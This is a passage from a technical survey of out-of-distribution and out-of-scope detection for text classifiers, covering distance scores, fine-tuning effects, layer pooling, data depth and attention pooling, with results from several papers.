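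In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use distance to decide which requests to send to a language model. They first run a small classifier derived from BERT and apply a version of the NNK-Means score to its embeddings. If the score is low, they keep the classifier's answer. Otherwise they send the request to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which chooses among the classifier's top three intents and "out of scope". They trained the Llama model on in-scope requests alone, creating out-of-scope examples by pairing a request with three wrong intents.

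On the same three public datasets, the system had an average F1 of 0.76, just above the 0.75 of Arora and colleagues' two-step method. The more telling results come from 6,492 real requests to a dialogue system run by Zaera and colleagues' company. Sending every request to the language model gave an F1 of 0.85, and sending only the doubtful ones gave 0.86, so the distance filter saved computation without lowering quality. Without fine-tuning, the system did worse the more requests they sent to the language model.

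Those requests came from outside a benchmark. When all of them were sent to the fine-tuned model, it caught 70% of the out-of-scope ones with a precision of only 51%, so about half of the requests it flagged were in scope.

*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) extends prompting to conversations among several people. It tests three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, both alone and combined with a fine-tuned BERT. None of the models in these comparisons is close to the strongest of 2026, so the finding that language models accept too many out-of-scope requests may be out of date. A fair rerun would need to include long lists of intents as well as out-of-scope requests from the same domain, since the older models did worst on these.

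Small encoders are still faster than language models. In tests by Arora and colleagues, a fine-tuned sentence encoder answered in 0.03 seconds, while Claude 3 Haiku, the fastest of the better language models, took 1.7 seconds. Researchers are still working on boundary methods for small encoders. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses embeddings from MiniLM, a compact encoder, and evaluates its method on the same three datasets as *DROID*: CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow.

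## From 2021: new topics, new styles and the effect of fine-tuning

From 2021 researchers began to test changes of task and changes of style separately, and found that fine-tuning made distance scores much worse at detecting a change of style. The earlier intent experiments had suggested that fine-tuning on the task improves distance scores, because it opens up empty space between the clusters of familiar requests. But nearly all the requests in those experiments were short messages to an assistant, and the unfamiliar ones asked for something new in much the same style, so the experiments couldn't show how a distance score reacts when only the style changes.

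### Two kinds of shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, gave the distinction the form that later work uses. They treat a text $x$ as a bundle of two sets of features. Semantic features $\phi_s$ help to predict the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$ don't:

$$p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x)), \qquad p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x))$$

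Semantic shift is a change in the semantic features, for example when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is a change in the background features alone, for example when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews from IMDB receives book reviews from Goodreads. Words of praise such as "beautifully" are about equally common on both sites, but "book" replaces "movie". Real inputs often shift in both ways, and Arora, Huang and He sort them by whichever change is larger. They leave out inputs meant for an entirely different task, because users usually know what a system is for.

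These definitions lead to a prediction about softmax confidence. If the two sets of features are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\, p(\phi_b(x) \mid y)\, p(y) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The background term has the same value for every label, so it cancels, and an ideal classifier's confidence stays the same however strange the background is. The same cancellation left confidence unchanged at the distant point (1, 10) in the earlier two-class example. A model of the whole text's probability does respond to a strange background, because any odd feature lowers the probability.

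Arora, Huang and He first tested the prediction on simulated data with 200 features, where they knew the true probabilities. Detection by confidence stayed at chance level however far they shifted the background features, but it generally did better than detection by the true density when they changed the semantic features. The two kinds of feature are harder to separate in real text, because a change of subject can also change how a word relates to the label. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a washing machine.

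### Confidence and perplexity on real text

For real text they compared two detectors of about the same size. One fine-tunes RoBERTa as a classifier and uses its softmax confidence. The other fine-tunes GPT-2, a small language model that reads from left to right, on the familiar texts without their labels. It then scores each new text by its perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

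Here $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the text's tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A high perplexity suggests unfamiliar text. Like Mahalanobis distance, perplexity measures how improbable a text is given the reference set, but it is computed from the tokens instead of a single embedding.

Two pairs of datasets tested semantic shift. In the first, the five most frequent categories of HuffPost news counted as familiar and the other 36 as unfamiliar. In the second, four of 14 classes of Wikipedia extracts counted as familiar. Confidence detected the unfamiliar texts with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.89, compared with 0.60 and 0.75 for perplexity.

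Another twelve pairs tested background shift. Six paired three sentiment datasets: SST-2 (short film reviews), IMDB (long film reviews) and Yelp (reviews of businesses). The other six paired SNLI, MNLI and RTE, three datasets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset was in turn the familiar set, with the other two in its group as unfamiliar. Perplexity performed best on eleven of the twelve pairs, often by a wide margin. With SST-2 familiar and Yelp unfamiliar, its AUROC was 0.99, against 0.58 for confidence.

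These background shifts are clear from vocabulary alone. A bag-of-words classifier trained on examples of both groups, which a real detector wouldn't have, reached about 0.97 or more on all twelve pairs. Confidence doesn't reflect the shifts because the classifier being monitored makes little use of the words that reveal them.

Two datasets differ in many ways at once, so Arora, Huang and He also ran two controlled experiments. In the first, they appended Wikipedia text to some SST-2 reviews, which they treated as familiar, and online comments to others, which they treated as unfamiliar. All the reviews came from the same source, so the two groups differed only in the attached text, which was 25 to 200 words long. Longer attachments improved detection by perplexity much more than detection by confidence. In the second experiment, they started with the 40 most frequent news categories as familiar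 and moved ten at a time to the unfamiliar side. Confidence responded to this change more than perplexity did.

Perplexity has its own weakness, repetition. One stress test for the sentence-pair task adds "and true is true" five times to the first sentence. Language models assign high probabilities to repeated phrases, so these strange inputs usually looked more familiar than ordinary ones, and the AUROC was 0.20. In another test, the two sentences were nearly identical except that one contained an antonym, and the AUROC fell to 0.05. At that level, the score wrongly ranks a strange input as more familiar than an ordinary one 19 times in 20, which is worse than chance, and anyone could get past such a filter by repeating themselves.

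### Distance before and after fine-tuning

Arora, Huang and He tested no distance score, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) did in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, which reports eight tests, four for each kind of shift. They measured class-wise Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa's embeddings before and after fine-tuning the model on the familiar classes.

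The table gives the share of unfamiliar texts that each score accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar texts, so lower is better. The first four rows are background shifts and the last four are semantic shifts. The last column combines the two distances.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Fine-tuned | Pre-trained | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 91% | 0% | 0% |
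| IMDB | SST-2 | 48% | 2% | 8% |
| Tweets (toxicity) | Wikipedia comments | 88% | 44% | 53% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | Tweets | 96% | 74% | 86% |
| HuffPost news | Other categories | 58% | 90% | 65% |
| AG News | Other categories | 64% | 88% | 63% |
| ROSTD | Out-of-scope requests | 1% | 31% | 1% |
| CLINC150 | Out-of-scope requests | 12% | 73% | 15% |

Fine-tuning improved detection on all four tests with new classes and worsened it on all four with a new style. On average, the share of texts accepted as familiar fell from 71% to 34% for new classes and rose from 30% to 81% for new styles. The nearest-neighbour score showed the same pattern. Softmax confidence did worse than distance on fine-tuned embeddings in both settings, accepting 57% of the new-class texts and 89% of the new-style texts.

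The 0% in the first row comes from an easy test. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19, so counting words would separate them almost as well. The advantage of pre-trained embeddings also depends heavily on the model. With BERT or the larger version of RoBERTa, distance on pre-trained embeddings accepted about 60% of the new-style texts instead of 30%, which was still better than the roughly 85% accepted after fine-tuning.

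Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, made a bolder case for not fine-tuning the model. They treated posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection sorted by topic, as familiar and seven datasets of other kinds of text as unfamiliar. Mahalanobis distance on pre-trained RoBERTa accepted no texts from six of the unfamiliar datasets as familiar, and 1.2% from the seventh. After ten epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary fine-tuning, it accepted between 9% and 29%, depending on the dataset. They call these semantic shifts, but the source and style change as much as the topic does.

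Length probably helps here too. Chen and colleagues count an average of 289 tokens per newsgroup post, far more than in most of the other datasets. The only misses were on IMDB, the only other dataset known to have texts of similar length. The pre-trained model missed very little even there, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The pre-trained model did much worse when familiar and unfamiliar classes came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues divided the HuffPost news categories into two groups, keeping near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" together. On pre-trained embeddings, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the nearest-neighbour score had 0.82. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.89 and the nearest-neighbour score 0.92. A bank that wants to catch banking questions it didn't plan for faces the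 same problem, so the near-perfect results don't apply to it.

### What fine-tuning removes

The angles between embeddings help to explain the trade-off. In pre-trained RoBERTa, the centres of the twenty newsgroup topics are on average 1.5° apart, while a typical post lies 4.3° from the centre of its own topic. The posts therefore form a single cluster that is easy to tell from other kinds of text, but the topics overlap within it. After one epoch of fine-tuning, Uppaal and colleagues measured 91° between the centres and 20° from a post to its own centre. A new topic can then fall between the clusters, but the embeddings now depend mostly on the label. A fine-tuned sentiment model can put a positive restaurant review in the same place as a positive film review, and no distance score can then separate them.

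Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting. They argue that fine-tuning gradually erases what RoBERTa learned in pre-training about general properties of text that the new task doesn't need. To test this, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict two such properties from the embeddings: sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning on SST-2 went on, accuracy on the task rose, but both probes and the detection of IMDB reviews got worse.

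This evidence is correlational, and one probe is nearly circular because length is the most obvious difference between SST-2 and IMDB. The second test is more persuasive because it changes how the model is trained. If forgetting causes the damage, training methods that preserve the pre-trained features should reduce it. Two such methods lowered the share of new-style texts accepted from 81% to 78% and 76%. A third, which trains only the output layer first and then the whole network, lowered it to 60% but raised the share of new classes accepted from 34% to 42%. The reductions for new-style texts fit the forgetting explanation, though even the best method stayed far above the pre-trained model's 30%.

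Uppaal and colleagues followed the change epoch by epoch. The table shows results after one and ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. It gives the accuracy on familiar texts and the share of unfamiliar texts that Mahalanobis distance accepted, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar texts.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | No fine-tuning | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | Accuracy, 1 → 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
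| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0% | 22% | 29% | 79% → 86% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 0.4% | 25% | 62% | 93.8% → 93.9% |
| HuffPost news → other categories | 94% | 63% | 48% | 75% → 89% |

In the first two rows, much of the loss in detection performance occurred in the first epoch. For IMDB, nine more epochs more than doubled the misses and raised accuracy by only a tenth of a point, so stopping early, as Uppaal and colleagues recommend, would have sacrificed almost no accuracy. In the third row, more training kept improving detection with Mahalanobis distance, but the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.93 after the first epoch and hardly changed afterwards. These results come from single training runs, although repeating some experiments over three runs gave similar results.

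Training a new output layer and freezing the rest of the network would avoid the damage, but on 20 Newsgroups this reached only 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

### Using both models at once

A designer who doesn't know which shift to expect can keep both models. The combined score of Chen and colleagues, which they call GNOME, measures the Mahalanobis distance in each embedding space and averages the two. The raw distances aren't comparable, because one space may produce much larger numbers than the other. GNOME therefore subtracts from each distance the mean for held-back familiar texts and divides by their standard deviation:

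$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d^2_{\text{pre}}(x) - m_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d^2_{\text{ft}}(x) - m_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Suppose familiar texts have a mean squared distance of 700 in both spaces, with a standard deviation of 50 in the pre-trained space and 100 in the fine-tuned one. A film review in an unusual style might have distances of 1,000 and 700, which are 6 and 0 standard deviations above the mean, so its combined score is their average, 3. A news story on a new topic might have distances of 700 and 1,300, which also give a score of 3. Familiar texts average 0, so the detector can flag both the review and the news story.

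Combining the two distances mixes useful signal from one space with noise from the other. On most of the eight tests GNOME did a little worse than the better of the two distances, and on tweets against Wikipedia comments it did clearly worse, accepting 86% of unfamiliar texts compared with 74%. Averaged over all eight tests, though, GNOME accepted 36.5%, compared with 50% for the pre-trained distance and 57% for the fine-tuned one. The best earlier method, which fine-tunes with a margin-based contrastive loss from Zhou and colleagues, accepted 45%.

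GNOME runs two models on every input, so some of its gain might come simply from combining models. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding up the distances from five separately fine-tuned models. That ensemble takes more compute than GNOME and still accepted 55% of unfamiliar texts, so GNOME's gain comes from the pre-trained embeddings. GNOME weights its two distances equally because the kind of unfamiliar text isn't known in advance. Someone who expects mostly new topics could give the fine-tuned distance more weight.

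### Smoothness between layers

Every distance score needs a reference set, but many organisations run models whose training data they have never seen. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, proposed a score called BLOOD that needs only the model's weights. It measures how sharply one layer's hidden state responds to tiny changes in the hidden state before it. The researchers hypothesise that training smooths the transitions between layers more for familiar text than for unfamiliar text.

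The Jacobian matrix $J$ of a step lists how much each output number changes per unit change in each input number. BLOOD sums the squares of its entries:

$$\phi_l(x) = \sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial (h_{l+1})_i}{\partial (h_l)_j}\right)^2$$

With two numbers per hidden state, a step with Jacobian entries 1, 0, 0 and 2 scores 5, the sum of their squares, and a rougher one with entries 3, 1, 0 and 4 scores 26. At 768 numbers the matrix has about 590,000 entries, and computing them all for every input would be slow, so BLOOD estimates the sum. It draws two random vectors $v$ and $w$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 and computes $(w^\top J v)^2$, which requires only one pass through the step. The average over many draws approaches the sum of squares, and the experiments used 50 draws. Jelenić and colleagues found that the score from the last step alone worked better more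 often than the average over all layers, which makes sense because fine-tuning changes the upper layers most.

With general news text as the unfamiliar input, BLOOD beat softmax confidence and most other methods that need no reference set. Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned model beat BLOOD in 15 of 16 comparisons, so a team with the training data has little reason to prefer BLOOD for this sort of input. BLOOD did better on hard tasks than easy ones. For RoBERTa trained to sort patents, BLOOD's AUROC was 0.90 with nine categories and 0.80 with two, while the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that a hard task changes the network more, which makes the steps between layers rougher for unfamiliar text and smoother for familiar text.

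They then tested each kind of shift. For new topics, they trained on half of the 20 Newsgroups classes and treated the other half as unfamiliar. For a new style, they trained on SST, the source of SST-2, and treated Yelp reviews as unfamiliar. They reported the results as AUROC.

| Shift, model | BLOOD | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, RoBERTa | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
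| New topics, ELECTRA | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| New style, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| New style, ELECTRA | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

ELECTRA is another pre-trained model of about RoBERTa's size. BLOOD scored highest on the change of style with both models, but 0.63 is a weak result. Perplexity from the fine-tuned GPT-2 of Arora, Huang and He reached 0.99 on nearly the same pair of datasets. BLOOD's comparison included neither perplexity nor distance on pre-trained embeddings, the two scores with the best record on background shift. Unlike BLOOD, however, both of those scores need familiar text.

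The figures below 0.5 in the table mean that ELECTRA was generally more confident about Yelp reviews than about the film reviews it was trained on, and that Yelp reviews tended to lie closer to its class centres. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that the models are better at classifying Yelp reviews because these are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion. Two years earlier, Arora, Huang and He had found that their classifier trained on SST-2 was right on 93.8% of familiar reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews.

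### Should a change of style lead to a refusal?

A detector that catches Yelp reviews perfectly would make the film-review classifier less useful. If the classifier received 1,000 film reviews and 1,000 Yelp reviews, refusing all the Yelp reviews would avoid 56 mistakes but lose 944 correct answers, and accuracy on the remaining inputs would fall slightly, from 94.1% to 93.8%. By contrast, a classifier trained on SNLI was right on 90.1% of SNLI sentence pairs and 67.5% of RTE pairs, so with 1,000 of each, refusing RTE would avoid 325 mistakes, lose 675 correct answers and raise accuracy from 78.8% to 90.1%.

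Chen and colleagues justify refusing in general by arguing that accuracy tends to drop significantly under a background shift, and that wrong answers do great harm in safety-critical uses. But among the twelve background shifts that Arora, Huang and He studied, accuracy fell by five points or more in only six, fell by less in three, and rose in three. They conclude that when the classifier still performs well, adapting the model to the new source may be better than detecting it, though in fields such as healthcare errors can do enough harm that abstaining is still better.

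Unfamiliarity alone doesn't tell these cases apart. Each of the six datasets has two unfamiliar partners, and in three of the six cases the partner that perplexity detected more easily was also the one with the lower accuracy. With SNLI as the training set, for example, MNLI was easier to detect than RTE, but the classifier was ten points more accurate on MNLI.

The case for refusal is much stronger under semantic shift, where every answer is wrong. A system could therefore refuse when the distance on fine-tuned embeddings is large, since that score responds mainly to new classes. When only the pre-trained distance is large, it could answer and set the text aside for checking. The tests described here don't measure whether such a policy helps, because they count it as a success when a detector rejects a style-shifted text that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

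If a deployed classifier has one new source of text, a more direct check is to label 200 of the new texts by hand. This takes an afternoon and is enough to tell an accuracy of 94% from one of 68%.

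## From 2022: which layer to read and how to pool the tokens

Fine-tuning removes much of the information about style from a classifier's last layer. GNOME recovers it by also running the pre-trained model, so every input goes through two models. From 2022, researchers looked for the same information inside the fine-tuned model, in its lower layers and in the tokens that a single embedding leaves out. Before then, they had usually used the last layer, taking the start marker's vector for a classifier and the mean of the token vectors for a model that writes text.

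### What different layers hold

A model with twelve layers computes eleven sets of hidden states before the last one, so a detector can read any of them with almost no extra computation. Probes suggest that, roughly, early layers stay close to the individual words, middle layers carry more of the grammar, and late layers more of the meaning. In a fine-tuned classifier, the late layers also encode more information about the label.

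This matters for a distance score because a text can be unfamiliar at any of these levels. A legal contract sent to a film-review classifier uses different words from a review, so the lower layers should separate it easily. A question to a bank's chatbot about a product it doesn't cover uses much the same words as the questions it does cover, so only a layer that represents meaning is likely to set it apart.

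Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of vector changes what a probe can recover in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 film reviews and probed its embeddings for ten properties, from sentence length to verb tense. Probes on the start marker's last-layer vector were right 56% of the time on average. Averaging the marker's vectors over all layers gave 59%, averaging all tokens in the last layer gave 60%, and averaging all tokens over all layers gave 70%. Accuracy on sentence length improved most, from 49% to 91%.

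### Averaging over tokens and layers

Chen, Bi and colleagues use the embedding that reached 70% for detection, under the name Avg-Avg. With $h_l^j$ the hidden state of token $j$ after layer $l$, in a text of $n$ tokens and a model of $L$ layers,

$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_l^j$$

The score is still Mahalanobis distance, so a team with an existing detector only has to swap the embedding and refit the means and the covariance matrix.

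They fine-tuned RoBERTa in turn on SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC, a set of questions sorted by answer type. Datasets from other tasks served as unfamiliar text. The table gives averages over the four familiar datasets. The last column is the share of unfamiliar texts accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Tokens | Layers | AUROC | Unfamiliar texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
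| Start marker | Last | 0.967 | 17.4% |
| Mean | Last | 0.970 | 14.8% |
| Start marker | All | 0.974 | 13.3% |
| Mean | All | 0.993 | 3.1% |

The margin-based training of Zhou and colleagues, the best earlier method in the comparison, accepted 12.5%. Each kind of averaging helps a little alone, and together they help far more than the sum of their separate gains. This is probably because the start marker is the same symbol in every text and has picked up little about its surroundings in the lowest layers, so those layers add little. The mean of all tokens in a low layer, by contrast, is close to an average of word vectors, which summarizes the text's vocabulary. Vocabulary alone is enough to tell many of these datasets apart, as the bag-of-words classifier of Arora, Huang and He showed.

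The gain depends heavily on the kind of shift. With SST-2 as the familiar set, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.98 for IMDB reviews and from 0.75 to 0.82 for customer reviews of products. It barely changed for unseen categories of HuffPost news (0.834 to 0.838) and CLINC150's out-of-scope requests (0.976 to 0.979). Some of the IMDB gain must come from length, because IMDB reviews differ in length from SST-2's and length is the property easiest to read from the new embedding.

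Averaging all twelve layers worked almost as well as choosing the best ones. Chen, Bi and colleagues searched for the best combination of each size, using the test data to pick it, which a real designer couldn't do. Performance rose up to about four layers and then stayed nearly flat. The best combination had seven layers and beat the average of all twelve by only 0.3 points of AUROC. Changing the encoder mattered less than changing the pooling. After fine-tuning on the familiar classes, a RoBERTa model already trained to produce sentence embeddings accepted 13.4% of unfamiliar texts with its usual embedding and 3.0% with Avg-Avg.

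### Depth instead of distance

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, also average over layers, but they replace the distance with a data depth, which measures how central a point is in a cloud of other points. The idea goes back to John Tukey's 1975 work on extending the median to many dimensions. Their detector, TRUSTED, compares a new text only with reference examples that got the label the classifier predicts for it.

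To compute the depth, the detector draws a random direction and projects the new embedding and the reference embeddings onto it, so that each becomes a single number. It counts the share of reference examples on either side of the new text and keeps the smaller share. If 480 of 1,000 examples lie on one side and 520 on the other, the result is 0.48, and if 10 lie on one side, it is 0.01. The depth is the average over $K$ random directions $u_k$:

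$$D(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\{p_k(z),\; 1-p_k(z)\}$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of reference examples with $u_k^\top z_i \le u_k^\top z$. A low depth means an unfamiliar text. The method assumes no bell curve and needs no matrix inverse, and its cost grows only in proportion to the number of directions, examples and dimensions.

A drawback of depth is that it counts how many examples lie beyond a point without regard to which directions vary little. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 4 and 0.25, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) had squared Mahalanobis distances of 1 and 16. If the reference set is Gaussian, their depths are about 0.20 and 0.19, because most random directions mix the two axes and the wide axis then dominates the spread. Depth therefore obscures differences along the low-variance directions, which detectors for fine-tuned classifiers rely on.

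Colombo and colleagues averaged their results over 1,440 configurations because earlier comparisons mostly used a single trained model. The configurations combined four familiar datasets, eight unfamiliar ones, three encoders, three random seeds and several stages of fine-tuning. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Score | Last layer | All layers, joined end to end | Mean of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
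| Mahalanobis distance | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.812 |
| Depth | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.970 |

At the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar texts, depth computed on the layer mean wrongly flagged 15% of familiar ones, compared with 20% for last-layer Mahalanobis distance and 46% for softmax confidence. Depth scored higher than last-layer Mahalanobis distance when SST-2 was the familiar set (0.94 against 0.86), but slightly lower when it was TREC (0.98 against 0.99). On RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance also overtook depth after about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

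Averaging the layers badly damaged Mahalanobis distance in these experiments but improved it in those of Chen, Bi and colleagues, although both groups used the same four familiar datasets. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged layers fit a Gaussian poorly. That can't be a general explanation, because Avg-Avg reached 0.993 with the same Gaussian assumption. The covariance matrix may explain the difference. The usual version shares one matrix between all classes, whereas Colombo and colleagues seem to use one per class, since they measure distance to the predicted class and mention the burden of storing a matrix for each. A class with too few examples can't supply an invertible matrix. This explanation is a guess, and until someone compares the two versions, it is safer to check that averaging layers helps a Mahalanobis detector before relying on it.

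### A score at every layer

A detector can score every layer and combine the scores, instead of averaging the vectors and scoring once. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* starts with a plot of AUROC by layer for a model fine-tuned on SST-2. The best layer changed with the unfamiliar dataset and with the score, and it was rarely the last. In another test, with a BERT model that sorted online comments by emotion, the layers most useful for spotting sentence pairs from RTE differed from those most useful for spotting newsgroup posts, and the last layer was not the most useful for either.

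The procedure has four steps:

1. At every layer, score the new text against every class. With twelve layers and 20 classes this gives a table of 240 scores.
2. For each class, combine its twelve scores into one.
3. Take the smallest of the resulting 20 numbers.
4. Flag the text if that number exceeds a threshold.

The second step can be a plain average, but the better versions train an anomaly detector on the reference set's scores. Suppose positive film reviews typically score about 1 at an early, a middle and a late layer, while a positive restaurant review scores 4, 2 and 1. A last-layer detector uses only the final 1 and accepts the restaurant review. A detector trained on the whole sequence can reject it, because no film review has that pattern. One such detector is the isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and flags points that take few splits to separate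 from the rest.

With cosine similarity as the underlying score, each layer gives only one score, because the comparison runs over the whole reference set. An implementation has to exclude each reference example from its own comparison. Otherwise the example's nearest neighbour is itself, with a cosine of 1 in every layer, and the detector learns a pattern that no new text can match.

The accompanying benchmark, MILTOOD-C, covers 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish. The paper gives the benchmark's size as 186 pairs of datasets and four models in one place, and as 180 pairs and six models in another. It also mentions tasks with up to 150 classes, although the dataset with the most classes on its list, Banking77, has 77. The last column of the results below is for an oracle that always picks the best single layer, which is possible only with access to the unfamiliar test data.

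| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Mean over layers | Isolation forest | Depth | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Depth | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The last layer is rarely the best, but reading only that layer scores three to five points below the oracle for Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity. For depth, the gap is 24 points.

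Plain averaging across layers works for cosine similarity but fails for Mahalanobis distance, probably because cosines always lie between −1 and 1, while raw Mahalanobis distances can be much larger at one layer than at another and dominate the average. A trained anomaly detector can correct for this. Only the cosine-based combinations beat the oracle, which is possible because the pattern across layers contains more information than any single layer. The best of them, which used depth as the anomaly detector, wrongly flagged 2% of familiar texts, compared with 22% for last-layer cosine similarity.

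TRUSTED's method, which averages the layers first and then computes the depth, scored only 0.74 on the benchmark, against the 0.97 that Colombo and colleagues reported. Restricting the test to English raised it only to 0.75. A three-point lead in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a scoring method will lead elsewhere.

The 0.99 calls for similar caution. The unfamiliar texts in MILTOOD-C come from other datasets, so they usually differ from the familiar ones in source and style as well as topic, whereas tests on Banking77 hold out some classes of the same dataset. One of MILTOOD-C's dataset pairs even consists of TREC's questions under six broad labels and TREC's questions under 50 narrow ones, which a detector of unfamiliar text has no basis for telling apart.

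### When a mean hides the anomaly

Combining layers doesn't help if pooling has already discarded the evidence within each layer. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens and hidden states of two numbers. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No unfamiliar token is near a familiar one, yet both kinds of text have a mean near (0, 0). Any score computed from the mean, whether Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or depth, therefore does no better than chance.

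Exact cancellation is unlikely in real hidden states, which have hundreds of dimensions. But if ten of a text's 500 tokens are very unusual, they shift the mean by only a fiftieth of their average deviation.

Their method replaces the mean with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. It starts from the split of Mahalanobis distance along independent axes that Kamoi and Kobayashi used, with the scaling moved into vectors $w_j$:

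$$d^2(\bar z) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (w_j^\top \bar z - w_j^\top \mu)^2, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j w_j^\top$$

Here $\bar z$ is the mean of the text's token vectors. Each $w_j$ points along one axis, and its length is 1 divided by the standard deviation along that axis, so variances of 4 and 0.25 give the vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 2).

In this form each direction uses the same mean $\bar z$, and nothing requires that. Hofmann and colleagues let every direction, which they call a head, pool the tokens for itself:

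$$s_j(Z) = \sum_{t} a_t\, w_j^\top z_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_j^\top z_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\beta\, w_j^\top z_{t'})}$$

$Z$ is the set of token vectors $z_t$ in one text, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along $w_j$. The method pools all the tokens of the reference set in the same way, giving $s_j(R)$, and adds up the squared differences over $M$ heads:

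$$d^2(Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(s_j(Z) - s_j(R)\big)^2$$

One head is enough to separate familiar from unfamiliar texts in the toy case. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the tokens of a familiar text have dot products of 2 and −2 with $w$, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the pooled value is 1.93. The reference set also pools to 1.93, so the squared distance is 0. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a dot product of 0 with $w$, so the text pools to 0 and its squared distance is 3.7. With $\beta = 0$, all the weights are equal and both kinds of text pool to 0, so the distance no longer separates them.

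Setting $\beta$ to zero turns attention pooling into a plain mean. If there are also as many heads as dimensions, and all texts have the same length, the formula becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance with mean pooling. AP-OOD therefore generalises the older score, and $\beta$ controls how far the two differ.

The vectors $w_j$ no longer come from a covariance matrix. The method learns them, with the language model frozen, by minimising

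$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^2(Z_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \lVert w_j \rVert^2$$

over $N$ reference texts. The first term makes familiar texts score low. Alone, it would shrink every $w_j$ to zero, and the second term prevents that. The balance between them is easy to see at $\beta = 0$ for a single head with a fixed direction. If the reference texts have variance $\sigma^2$ along that direction and the head has length $a$, the loss is $a^2\sigma^2 - \log a^2$, which is smallest at $a = 1/\sigma$. That is the Mahalanobis scaling.

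But no term in the loss makes the heads differ. When Hofmann and colleagues trained one head alone and then again alongside a second, that head ended up the same both times, so the heads differ only because they start from different random vectors. The full method also gives each head several vectors, called queries, which share one set of weights.

### What attention pooling gains

The main test uses a model that summarizes BBC news articles from the XSUM dataset and treats four other kinds of text as unfamiliar. A second test uses a model that translates English into French. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar texts accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Deep SVDD, the strongest competing method on the summarization inputs, trains a small network to map reference embeddings close to a central point, then scores a text by how far its mapped embedding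 is from that point.

| Score | Summarization, inputs | Translation, inputs | Translation, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD | 4.7% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| Deep SVDD | 27.8% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 39.7% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60.6% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Perplexity | – | – | 77.1% |

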